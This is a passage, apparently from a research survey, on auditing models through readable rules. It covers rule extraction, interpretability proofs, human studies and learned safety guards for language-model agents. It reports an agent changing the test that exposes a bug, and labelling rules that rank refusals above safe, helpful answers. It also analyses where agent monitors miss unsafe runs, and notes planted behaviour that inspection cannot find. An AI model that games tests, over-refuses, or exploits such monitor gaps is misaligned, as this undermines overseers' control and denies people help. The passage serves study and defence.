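An auditor might also compare two systems by comparing the rules extracted from each. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested this on two small control tasks, cart-pole and Acrobot, with eight separately trained agents for each. In cart-pole, four numbers describe the situation. Liu split the range of each number into four parts, giving 256 cells, and extracted rules of the form "in this cell, push left". A rule entered an agent's rule bank if the agent had taken that action in that cell at least eight times and at least 70% of the time.

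The overlap between two banks $A$ and $B$ is the number of rules they share divided by the number of different rules in the two together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average overlap was 0.56 for cart-pole and about 0.10 for Acrobot. Liu then compared two cart-pole agents with an overlap of 0.58, whose rules gave the same action in all 77 cells that both banks covered. On 10,000 fresh states, these agents chose the same action 51.4% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen between the two possible actions at random.

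One reason seems to be that each agent learned to steer only in the situations it usually gets into, and to do one fixed thing elsewhere. In 5,000 states from the second agent's games, that agent divided its choices almost evenly between left and right, while the first made the same choice 4,994 times. In 5,000 states from the first agent's games, the second made the opposite choice every time. The rules came from each agent's own record, so they gave little information about situations that only the other agent reached. The cells are also large, and two agents can share a rule for a cell while behaving differently at most points inside it.

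This is a small study by a single author, and the 51.4% comes from one pair of agents with very different abilities. One kept the pole up for the full 500 steps in its test games, while the other lasted 131 steps on average. They were very unlikely to behave alike, so the result shows that a high overlap can be misleading, but not how often it is.

Liu also made cart-pole agents obey their own extracted rules during training. The rules then covered 76% of the states in test games instead of 48%, but within the covered states, the agents' own preferences matched the rules only 68% of the time, compared with 89% without the restriction. Whenever a rule applied, the agent could take only the action it prescribed. The record therefore never contained any evidence against the rule, so the program never withdrew a rule from any of the eight agents. Auditors would have the same difficulty if they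 checked rules against the records of a system that already enforces them.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logic programs from agents and measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. It criticises some earlier summaries of agents' behaviour for relying on limited records, with no formal way to tell how well the summaries apply to new situations.

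### Rules for what a transformer attends to

Most language models are transformers, which are harder to describe with an automaton than recurrent networks. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers inside the network are hard to interpret individually, so researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. People then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

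Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to replace these labels with explicit rules for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each attention layer has several heads that work separately. For a particular head, whether a feature is active at token $t$ depends on the total

$$\sum_{i \leq t} a_{t,i}\, v_i,$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $i$, and $v_i$ is how strongly token $i$ promotes the feature. The simplest rules are skip-grams, which activate a feature when one token appears anywhere after another. One feature in the first layer, for example, is mostly explained by "then" appearing somewhere after "If".

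Because the attention shares add up to 1, a token can also suppress a feature by drawing attention away from the token that promotes it. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. One feature is active on "com" after "://" and so appears to mark the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. Suppose that "://" has a strength of 1 and usually gets 90% of the attention, for a total of 0.9. If "twitter" has a strength of −0.2 and takes 70% of the attention, leaving 20% for "://", the total drops to 0.2 − 0.14 = 0.06.

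Someone who labelled this feature from its strongest examples would see web addresses and have no reason to notice that none contained "twitter". The written rule includes the exception because it comes from the network's weights. To confirm that such words matter, the researchers inserted them into texts that activated first-layer features, and the activations fell further with each copy. They also found counting rules, where a feature depends on how often a word appears.

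The researchers sampled 100 features from each head and found that about 100 skip-gram rules described most of them well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still fitted them less well. The test was also fairly easy. Half of its examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and the other half did not activate it at all, so it left out the borderline cases where a rule is most likely to fail. Skip-grams alone also miss exceptions, which seem to be common, although Friedman and colleagues' figures for absence rules range from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of the features with skip-gram rules.

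Even if the rules fit well, an auditor would have a huge number to read. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so 100 rules for each of the 100 sampled features per head would come to 1.44 million rules. As in Boomer, no single rule determines the outcome. The rules also don't cover the layers between the attention layers, and in later layers their conditions refer to other features that also need explaining.

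### Turning an explanation into a proof

A description's fit to sampled texts has the same weakness as any other fidelity figure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used their understanding of a transformer to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

The researchers trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and one head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers studied the weights of one model and worked out that it attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Measurements on the other models fitted the same explanation. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 31 gets over three times as much attention as 30.

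There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all and get the exact accuracy. This would be infeasible for a larger model. A shorter proof has two parts: a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result above the true accuracy, and a record of that calculation for the specific model. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such a proof.

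One method checks the model only on sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The researchers proved that if the model is right on every such sequence that uses only an input's numbers and has the same largest and last number as the input, it must also be right on that input. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million, and the proved accuracy is still 95%.

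Shorter proofs have to bound parts of the model separately, which makes them pessimistic. Suppose that one part contributes $f(x,y)$ and another $g(y,z)$. A cheap lower limit for the total is

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y) + g(y,z)] \;\geq\; \min_{x,y} f(x,y) + \min_{y,z} g(y,z).$$

The right-hand side may combine the worst $y$ for $f$ with a different worst $y$ for $g$, although no actual input has both. If $g$ depends mostly on $y$, moving its average for each $y$ into the first term removes most of this error. That correction doubled the accuracy that one of the short proofs could establish:

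| Method | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also approximate two parts, with a crude limit on the errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The last row shows the main obstacle. The explanation accounts for the dominant pattern in each part of the model and leaves small remainders that look like noise and mostly cancel out in practice. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about their signs has to allow for a total of 1. Inside a network, the remainders also pass through several multiplications. Gross and colleagues found that the worst case for one such product was orders of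 magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why the errors don't build up.

The proved property also has a limit for an auditor, because an average accuracy of at least 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof does not locate them. A model with a deliberately planted mistake on a few thousand sequences could easily meet that bound. Testing one of these models on 10,000 random sequences would typically show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99.8%, so the proof offers certainty but a lower figure. By contrast, the proof for toy Pong ruled out any lost game.

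These proofs may be more useful for checking explanations. Proofs of the same length generally gave higher accuracies when the dominant pattern accounted for more of a model's attention, so a poor result suggests that the explanation has left something out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of how a network works, however people arrived at it.

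### Attempts on larger models

Writing a new proof by hand for each model and task would take too long for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a procedure that could produce one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary of features for many layers at once. The researchers tried it on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible gap between the model and its description at layer $l$, then

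$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double a difference, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to about 10 after ten layers. The procedure gives a meaningful limit within a single layer of the story model, but the limit for the whole model is too loose to rule anything out.

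Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once, while the proof handles one feature at a time. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. The researchers raised this to 60% by penalising interactions during training, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's internal numbers almost as well. So training a description to suit a proof may be easier than finding a proof for an existing description.

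In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a narrower result about image classifiers. They look for a circuit, a small part of a network that gives nearly the same output as the whole. A verifier takes the network and a copy of the circuit together and proves that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every image in a small region around chosen examples. This resembles the search for the maximum deviation between two mortgage models. Circuits found by sampling alone stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

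Even a perfect match doesn't identify a unique mechanism. One of their toy networks takes two yes-or-no inputs and always outputs the second. It contains two circuits that can do this. One copies the second input directly, and the other combines a component that copies the first input with one that computes whether the inputs differ. Both circuits match the network on every input, so proving the match doesn't show which one better explains how the network works. Surrogates for COMPAS had the same problem, with and without race among their inputs.

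*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the sparse networks that people read in place of a language model's original layers. In its opening example, a request activates features about growing a pathogen, and an auditor who reads those features would block it. After a slight rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

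They tested this kind of change on models from five families by replacing single words with synonyms and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. Averaged over a model's layers, the overlap after the worst replacements they found was between 0.37 and 0.79, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. Some of these differences may accurately reflect a change in what the model itself computes, since a single synonym changed the predicted next token 21% of the time in their GPT-2 experiments.

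To separate the two possibilities, Ladner and Althoff calculate how far a replacement network can differ from the original layer. For a sparse autoencoder $g$, which tries to reproduce its input $h$, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\max_j |h_j - g(h)_j| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } H,$$

where $H$ is a region of internal states that covers the reworded versions of a sentence they tried. A verifier proves an upper limit on $\delta$, and a search for bad cases gives a lower one. Both limits rose in the later layers of GPT-2, so the growing gap was not merely a weakness of the verifier. The researchers consider it arguably too large there for the features to mean much.

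Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's limits in mind reduced the proved gap by about 90%, and the retrained autoencoder also used fewer features at a time. But only two or three of the 20 main features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the text was reworded. The researchers attribute this largely to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording, which improving the autoencoder cannot fix.

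These proofs cover one layer at a time. The researchers have applied them to replacement networks for models as large as Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. A proof for a whole model would also have to show that every possible output of one layer falls within the region checked for the next. In the GPT-2 layer the researchers studied most closely, the checked region was about five times too small.

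A faithful replacement network can also lack a feature for something the model does, which leaves the auditor nothing to read for that behaviour. Ladner and Althoff suggest that a gap that stays large despite retraining may be a sign of this. Theorists have proved, under common cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a network can sometimes plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find.

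## Whether people notice a bad model when they can read it

The case for readable rules depends on people recognising a bad rule when they read it. Researchers have seldom tested whether they do. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, complain that papers on readable models often rely on the results looking sensible to a human reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found in experiments that showing people a model's formula could make them worse at correcting its large mistakes.

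### Guessing apartment prices with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran four experiments whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, with help from a model. The simpler of two models computed the price in dollars as

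$$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Two groups used this model, one with its formula shown and the other with only the predicted price. Two more groups used a model with six extra features, such as maintenance fees and distance to the subway, again with or without its formula. The last group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and both models gave the same rounded price for nearly all apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

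Participants practised on ten apartments and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

The short formula helped people guess what the model would predict, but it didn't lead them to follow the model more closely on the ten ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were. Their estimates were about as far from its predictions as those of people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, though they reported slightly more confidence in their model.

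The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the two-bathroom apartment at $1.19 million, though it had sold for $649,000. It priced the three-bathroom apartment, which the researchers had invented, at about $1.5 million. Participants with a model gave higher estimates for both apartments than participants without one. For the three-bathroom apartment, those who could see a formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who could not.

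This effect was small. The published statistics imply an average gap of about $37,000, while individual answers typically varied by about $200,000. The planned comparison for the two-bathroom apartment found no significant difference, but when the researchers later added a comparison of people's errors, those who saw a formula did worse.

### Why the formula got in the way

The later experiments changed the procedure to find out where the effect came from:

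| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the US | Worse correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the people saw a warning | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

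Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers on the screen overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. In the first two experiments, the guessing step may also have contributed. People who knew the formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, and after entering that figure, they may have kept their own estimate close to it. People without the formula entered a lower figure, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. But the effect appeared again in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so that step can't be the whole explanation.

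The warning in the fourth experiment said that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take this into account. It moved their estimates away from the model's price. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the warning did equally well with and without the formula. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, some gap between the two groups remained, and the statistics don't clearly show that the warning reduced it. The results are consistent with overload, but the researchers inferred it from people's estimates rather than measuring their attention directly.

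The warning appeared only on apartments that the model overpriced, so the experiment did not test whether people would also override the model on an unusual apartment that it priced well. The people who wrote the warning also knew where the fault was. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. In the loan example, such a detector could flag low earners with few debts. It would probably not have flagged pneumonia patients with asthma, because asthma is common.

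They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, which the third experiment supports, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it.

### What slows down a reader of rules

Lage and colleagues tested rule sets rather than a formula like the apartment model. They wrote rules about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Of the 900 people they recruited online, they kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over any question. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check a given recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the recommendation was correct.

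Newly defined concepts slowed people down the most. Going from one new concept to five added about 20 seconds per question, while going from two lines to ten added about 10 seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules added a few seconds at most. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This is a drawback for learning systems that define new concepts to shorten their rules.

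None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because people took the time they needed. Lage and colleagues expect a time limit would turn the delays into mistakes. Their longest rule sets had about ten lines, whereas the sets Orange learned in the tests described earlier averaged 175 rules.

People were least accurate, and usually slowest, on questions about what would happen if a fact changed. An auditor looking for untrained behaviour often asks such questions. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also found them harder in a study with 340 people and 27,600 trials. Participants tried to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, using a decision tree, a list of weights, or both. The weights helped most with wine, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. People predicted the network's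 answers less accurately when they had to remember the tree than when they could look at it, so an auditor should keep the rules in view.

*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) points out that models that add up scores, as Boomer does, are especially hard to follow when several rules concern the same quantity. Suppose a lender's rules subtract 0.2 from the score for a debt ratio over 0.3, another 0.3 for a ratio over 0.5, and another 0.4 for a ratio over 0.7. An applicant with a ratio of 0.8 loses 0.9 in total, a number that appears in none of the rules.

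In a small user study reported in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), people rated raw rules as much less interpretable than summaries that listed or graphed the factors behind a prediction. But a summary that attributes 60% of an applicant's risk to debt leaves out the thresholds and the default rule, which an auditor needs to find gaps.

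### When learned rules help people and when they hurt

Other experiments have tested whether people perform a task better after reading rules that a machine learned for it. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave 43 cognitive science students a made-up chemistry problem that, unknown to them, had the same logical structure as the relation "grandparent". Of the 22 who first tried to work out the rules from examples, only one succeeded. The others averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test. After they read rules that an inductive logic programming system had learned, their average on a similar test rose to 5.24. The remaining 21 students, who went straight to the rules, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

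So people can use rules that they could not have discovered. However, these rules were correct, and the students only had to apply them. Readers can easily misunderstand what a rule covers. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 78 students read short programs for family relations without being told which relation each program defined. Only 28 correctly named "grandfather", and 32 named "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself. Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandson" for the grandparent relation. An auditor who made this mistake with a lending rule would be wrong about which applicants it affects.

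Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that learned rules can also make people perform worse. Their participants played noughts and crosses disguised as a game about islands and resources. The main comparison involved 58 people with middling scores on a first test. Half practised with explanations based on learned rules, and the other half without.

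The rule for winning in two moves was short. The player had to make a move that gave them two pairs and left their opponent none, where a pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. People who received this explanation did better than those who did not ($p = 0.028$). The rule for winning in three moves had seven clauses, and people did worse after studying it ($p = 0.005$). Explaining how to win in one move made no clear difference.

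Since the researchers tested three kinds of position, a cautious threshold for significance would be about 0.017. Only the harm, not the benefit, meets it. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either way, so both results need repeating.

Ai and colleagues propose that a learned rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. They assume that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules, and estimate the number of possible programs with $n$ clauses as

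$$m^n p^{(1+j)n},$$

where $m$ is the number of templates for a clause, $p$ is the number of basic concepts and $j$ is the most conditions a clause can have. In their game, $m$ is 4 and both $p$ and $j$ are 2, so every extra clause multiplies the number by 32. There are about a million possible programs with four clauses and 34 billion with seven. When participants described their strategies, the online group rarely covered more than two clauses' worth of the three-move rule, and a group of students rarely covered more than four.

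The harm seems to come from learning only part of a rule, which is less of a danger for an auditor who can look back at the text. Reading order may also matter, since Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood learned concepts better when they started with the simpler ones.

### Readers with expertise

A few studies have used readers who know the subject. For *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model in the Game of Bridge* (2020), bridge experts analysed a learned decision tree for a bidding decision. The researchers chose a fairly small tree because the experts would have struggled to follow a large one, but the experts still found trees harder to read than rules. The researchers and experts together reduced the tree to five readable rules, which were right 90.6% of the time. The experts were asked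 to simplify a good model, so the study is weak evidence about whether they would have noticed a bad one.

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested finance and risk professionals and AI researchers on simplified models for loans and fraud. Participants correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of their answers. The finance professionals most often preferred rules that give only the direction of each effect, while the AI researchers preferred point scores. This is encouraging, but a reader can know what the rule "income over 50: approve" does without suspecting that the rule depends on missing guarantors.

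### Language models as readers

An auditor with hundreds of rules might give them to a language model, but language models also have trouble with long lists. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measured how well they follow lists of simple rules about words. Performance barely fell with up to eight rules, then got increasingly worse with longer lists. One of the models tested, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024, and newer models can probably handle longer lists.

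*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested language models as judges, using the 57 rules in OpenAI's guidelines for its models' behaviour. The judges reported violations of a rule less often when given all 57 rules than when given only that rule. The comparison doesn't show which judgments were correct, but a judge is hard to rely on if its answer about one rule changes because it was also given others.

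Giving a language model one rule at a time would avoid this problem. This approach works well for additive models. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* gives the language model one graph at a time, so it can analyse models too large for a single prompt. With rules, an auditor would have to attach the earlier conditions to each line of a list and leave the search for conflicts to a solver.

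### Are these readers anything like auditors?

The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public who priced one apartment at a time and were not looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experts, or people reading trees or rule lists, might behave differently.

The researchers' own work gives good reason to think that reading a model can help people find its flaws. They chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they had read the formula and could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They add that finding such weak spots would have been harder with a black box. Their audit succeeded even though seeing the same formula did not help participants catch the mistake. But the researchers had the advantage of having built the model, and they could examine it as a whole without having to price a particular apartment.

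The experiments are more relevant to people who approve individual decisions with a model on the screen, such as loan officers. A lender should not assume that showing loan officers the model's formula will help them catch more of its mistakes.

Experts have limited attention too. The pneumonia team overlooked the patterns for chest pain and heart disease for years, and specialists in logic misread their own six-rule list. These are anecdotes, and none of the experiments above measured how often a professional auditor finds a fault in a set of rules.

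A study of whether people notice a bad model when they read it would need models with known faults. *Pando* (2026) shows one way to create them. It trained language models to follow randomly generated decision trees with up to four questions, so the researchers knew exactly which inputs should matter. A study of rule auditors could plant faults directly in the rules. It should include several kinds, because a reader might be good at finding one and bad at finding another. Examples include a harmful pattern in one line, a conflict between two rules, a default that covers people missing from the data, and a rule that depends on something the records leave out.

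It would also need models without planted faults, because an auditor who calls every model faulty would otherwise get a perfect score. *How to train your model organism* (2026) has a suitable format, though its auditors are AI agents. The agent starts with ten examples of a medical model's behaviour, only three of which show the planted bias, and can then test the model on cases it writes itself. It has a limited budget, and must finish by judging the model biased, clean or inconclusive and describing any bias. A grader compares the description with the planted bias.

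The researchers should randomly assign human auditors who know the field to read the rules, query the model without seeing the rules, or do both. Every group should have the same models and the same amount of time. Further groups could get help deciding where to look, such as a solver's list of conflicts or the applicant on whom two models disagree most. Some of these alerts should be false alarms, to test whether auditors trust them too much.

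Such a study would need many auditors. If auditors who only query the model find half of the faults and those who also read the rules find 70%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 90 auditors per group if each examined one faulty model, and fewer if each examined several.

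## Learned safety rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, delete files or steer a robot. Nobody can read such a model the way they can read a short list of rules. Some developers therefore add a guard, a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it. If the guard consists of rules, people can at least read those.

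Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language for writing such rules by hand. Each rule has an event that starts the check, some conditions, and a response. In plain words, one of their rules for a household robot is:

```
before pouring:
    if the target is not on the list of things that may get wet: stop
```

The rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions the robot carried out from up to 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59% to 54%. But Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of these same risks.

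Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, tested expert rules of this kind on other robot runs, with their own labels, and the rules missed 35 of the 52 unsafe runs. For agents that run code, the expert rules missed only one of 38 unsafe runs but wrongly flagged 31 safe ones. AutoSpec is a program designed to correct both kinds of mistake by learning from examples.

### How AutoSpec revises a rule

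The program starts with the expert rules and a collection of recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It then repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules to every run and collects the false alarms and the misses.
2. An inductive logic programming system looks for the smallest combination of conditions that holds in the missed unsafe runs and in none of the wrongly flagged safe ones.
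3. The program turns those conditions into possible edits. It can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition, or add a new rule.
4. It scores each edited rule set on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it beats the current rules.

The last step, which Ma and colleagues call verification, is a test on recorded runs rather than a proof. The conditions are short programs that check, for example, whether a command deletes files. They come from a fixed library of 16 to 24 for each type of agent.

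In their worked example, the first rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that run package managers, which are programs that download software, so AutoSpec adds an exception. The rule also misses a script that sends login credentials to an outside computer, so AutoSpec adds a second rule:

```
flag if: network call, and not a package manager
flag if: reads credentials, and contacts an outside host
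otherwise: allow
```

A reader can question each line. Nine safe scripts support the exception, but it covers everything the program classifies as a package manager. The last line is the default rule, which permits any action nobody thought to describe, whereas the default in the pneumonia rules is cautious.

It is unclear whether the "and" in the second line requires both conditions to hold at the same step. Ma and colleagues define a rule as applying to one event at a time, which would require this, but they say the conditions hold at different steps in this script. Under their definition, the new rule would miss the script that prompted it, unless the code behind one of the conditions keeps track of earlier steps. An auditor would have to read that code to find out.

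The score that AutoSpec tries to raise is mainly F1, which combines false alarms and misses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe runs the rules flag, $FP$ is the number of safe runs they flag, and $FN$ is the number of unsafe runs they miss. When the rules catch most unsafe runs, a miss lowers F1 only slightly more than a false alarm does. With 24 unsafe runs, for example, two misses and no false alarms give an F1 of 0.957, while two false alarms and no misses give 0.960. The pneumonia researchers, by contrast, weighted the dangerous mistake up to 30 times as heavily as the other. If two rule sets have the same F1, AutoSpec selects the one with higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the runs it flags are unsafe. That rule set also misses a larger share of the unsafe runs.

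### How many unsafe runs get through

To see how the rules handle new tasks, Ma and colleagues learned them from a random 70% of the runs and tested them on the other 30%:

| Agent | F1 on initial runs | F1 on held-out runs | Held-out unsafe runs missed | Held-out flags that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1 in 12 | none |
| Household robot | 0.889 | 0.842 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 5 |

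The rules flagged 91.7% of the code agent's unsafe runs, a recall of 0.917. At that rate, about 83 of every 1,000 unsafe runs would go ahead. The F1 score was higher, at 0.957, because it also takes false alarms into account, and the rules raised none.

The test was small. The paper reports rates rather than counts, but based on the dataset's size, the rules most likely missed 2 of the code agent's 24 unsafe runs. With so few runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. For the robot, the rules most likely missed 2 of 18 unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 4 of 12 safe ones, so they would have interrupted a third of the safe runs.

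The paper's abstract reports higher F1 scores, 0.98 and 0.93, from a table that is supposed to compare methods on held-out runs. The table's numbers don't fit that description. AutoSpec's result for code implies 48 unsafe runs, while the expert rules' result implies 38. AutoSpec's result for robots covers all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. Both F1 scores also match those AutoSpec reached on the runs it learned from, so the 70/30 test is better evidence.

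Even that test says little about new kinds of danger. The unsafe code runs come from 25 risk categories with up to four runs each, and a random split leaves most categories with examples on both sides. Holding back whole categories would have been a better test of untrained behaviour. The safe code runs may also have been too easy. A language model wrote them from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security conditions, the same kind of conditions from which AutoSpec builds its rules. (They can't all have avoided them, since the expert rules flagged 31.)

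In real use, the labels would have gaps too. Ma and colleagues expect many labels to come from users who approve or reject borderline actions when the agent asks. If the agent takes an unsafe action without asking and nobody notices the damage, that action never becomes a labelled example.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, go further and prove limits on the error rates of learned rules, though their rules stop coding agents that are likely to fail, not ones that are dangerous. At each step of a run, the monitor updates a score:

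$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}},$$

where $X_s$ is 1 if any rule applies at step $s$ and 0 otherwise. It stops the run when the score reaches 100. In their experiment, $\lambda$ was about 0.33 and $p$ was 0.78, so a step where a rule applies multiplies the score by about 1.07 and any other step multiplies it by about 0.77. The score therefore needs at least 73 steps to reach 100. That may be soon enough to save money on a long coding task, but it is far too slow to prevent a harmful deletion.

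The monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones. The computer-checked proof assumes that future failures resemble past ones, and that the same holds for successes. A new tool or kind of task could break that assumption.

### What practitioners thought of the rules

Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners, each with over a year's experience building or deploying machine-learning systems, to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language model that labelled runs as safe or unsafe. For each of four scenarios, they saw a recorded run, the correct label, and the explanation from each method. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the rules an average of 4.97 for how easy the decision was to understand, compared with 3.45 for the language model. The gap was larger for how easily they could improve the method (4.83 compared with 2.73) and whether they would trust it in production (4.80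 compared with 2.77).

The participants liked the rules and suggested specific edits in their written comments, but these ratings don't show that they could find a bad rule. Nobody asked them to look for faults, and they already had the correct label, which an auditor of new cases would lack. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a model's formula reported slightly more confidence in it but were sometimes worse at correcting its large mistakes.

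### Labels that come from explicit rules

AutoSpec's conditions are short programs, so an auditor can read both the rules and their conditions. Other conditions require judgement. *AgentGuard* (2026) learns guardrails for coding agents from their past misbehaviour. In its simplified example, an agent whose task is to fix a bug must not change the test that exposes the bug, unless the task is to correct the test. This rule is easy to understand, but applying it requires deciding whether a given test exposes the bug.

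Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, measured how well a language model makes judgements like this. Their hand-written rules label training data instead of blocking actions. Developers often train a language model on pairs of answers, with the better one labelled. In this method, another language model first fills in a form about the request and each answer. The form has ten possible topics and nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request asks for a method and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight rules use the form to give each answer one of five verdicts, and the answer with the better verdict is labelled as the better one.

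The form has $10 \times 2^9 = 5{,}120$ possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. A solver proved that rules with different verdicts never conflict, but 476 combinations have no rule. Most of these involve topics the form classifies as out of scope. Others are more ordinary, such as when a user asks about a sensitive subject without requesting a method or giving a special reason for asking. One example from the study's instructions, "Why are some chemical reactions dangerous?", seems to fit. No rule applies whether the answer is informative or a refusal, so the question and answer produce no training example.

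The researchers considered 481 pairs for training. Only 7 of the 836 answers in those pairs fell into a gap. This rate is a poor guide to how often answers would fall into a gap elsewhere, because the researchers had selected pairs that an earlier run of the rules could label.

Reading the rules exposed a different kind of fault:

```
if the topic is sensitive,
   and the request asks for a method or steps,
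   and the answer gives useful information without refusing: harmful
```

The form has no question about whether the information is dangerous, so the rule treats a safe alternative the same as harmful help. The form's definition of self-harm includes requests for help with coping, so a request for steps to cope with a crisis counts as a sensitive request for a method. Under these rules, good advice would get the worst of the five verdicts, and a refusal would get the second best. In 90 of the 465 training pairs, a refusal beat an answer that this rule had marked harmful, though Lyu and Rahmani did not check how many of those answers were safe.

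The solver could not have found this fault, because the rules are consistent and their formal representation does not include the missing distinction. Finding the fault required someone who knew that a useful answer to a sensitive request can be safe.

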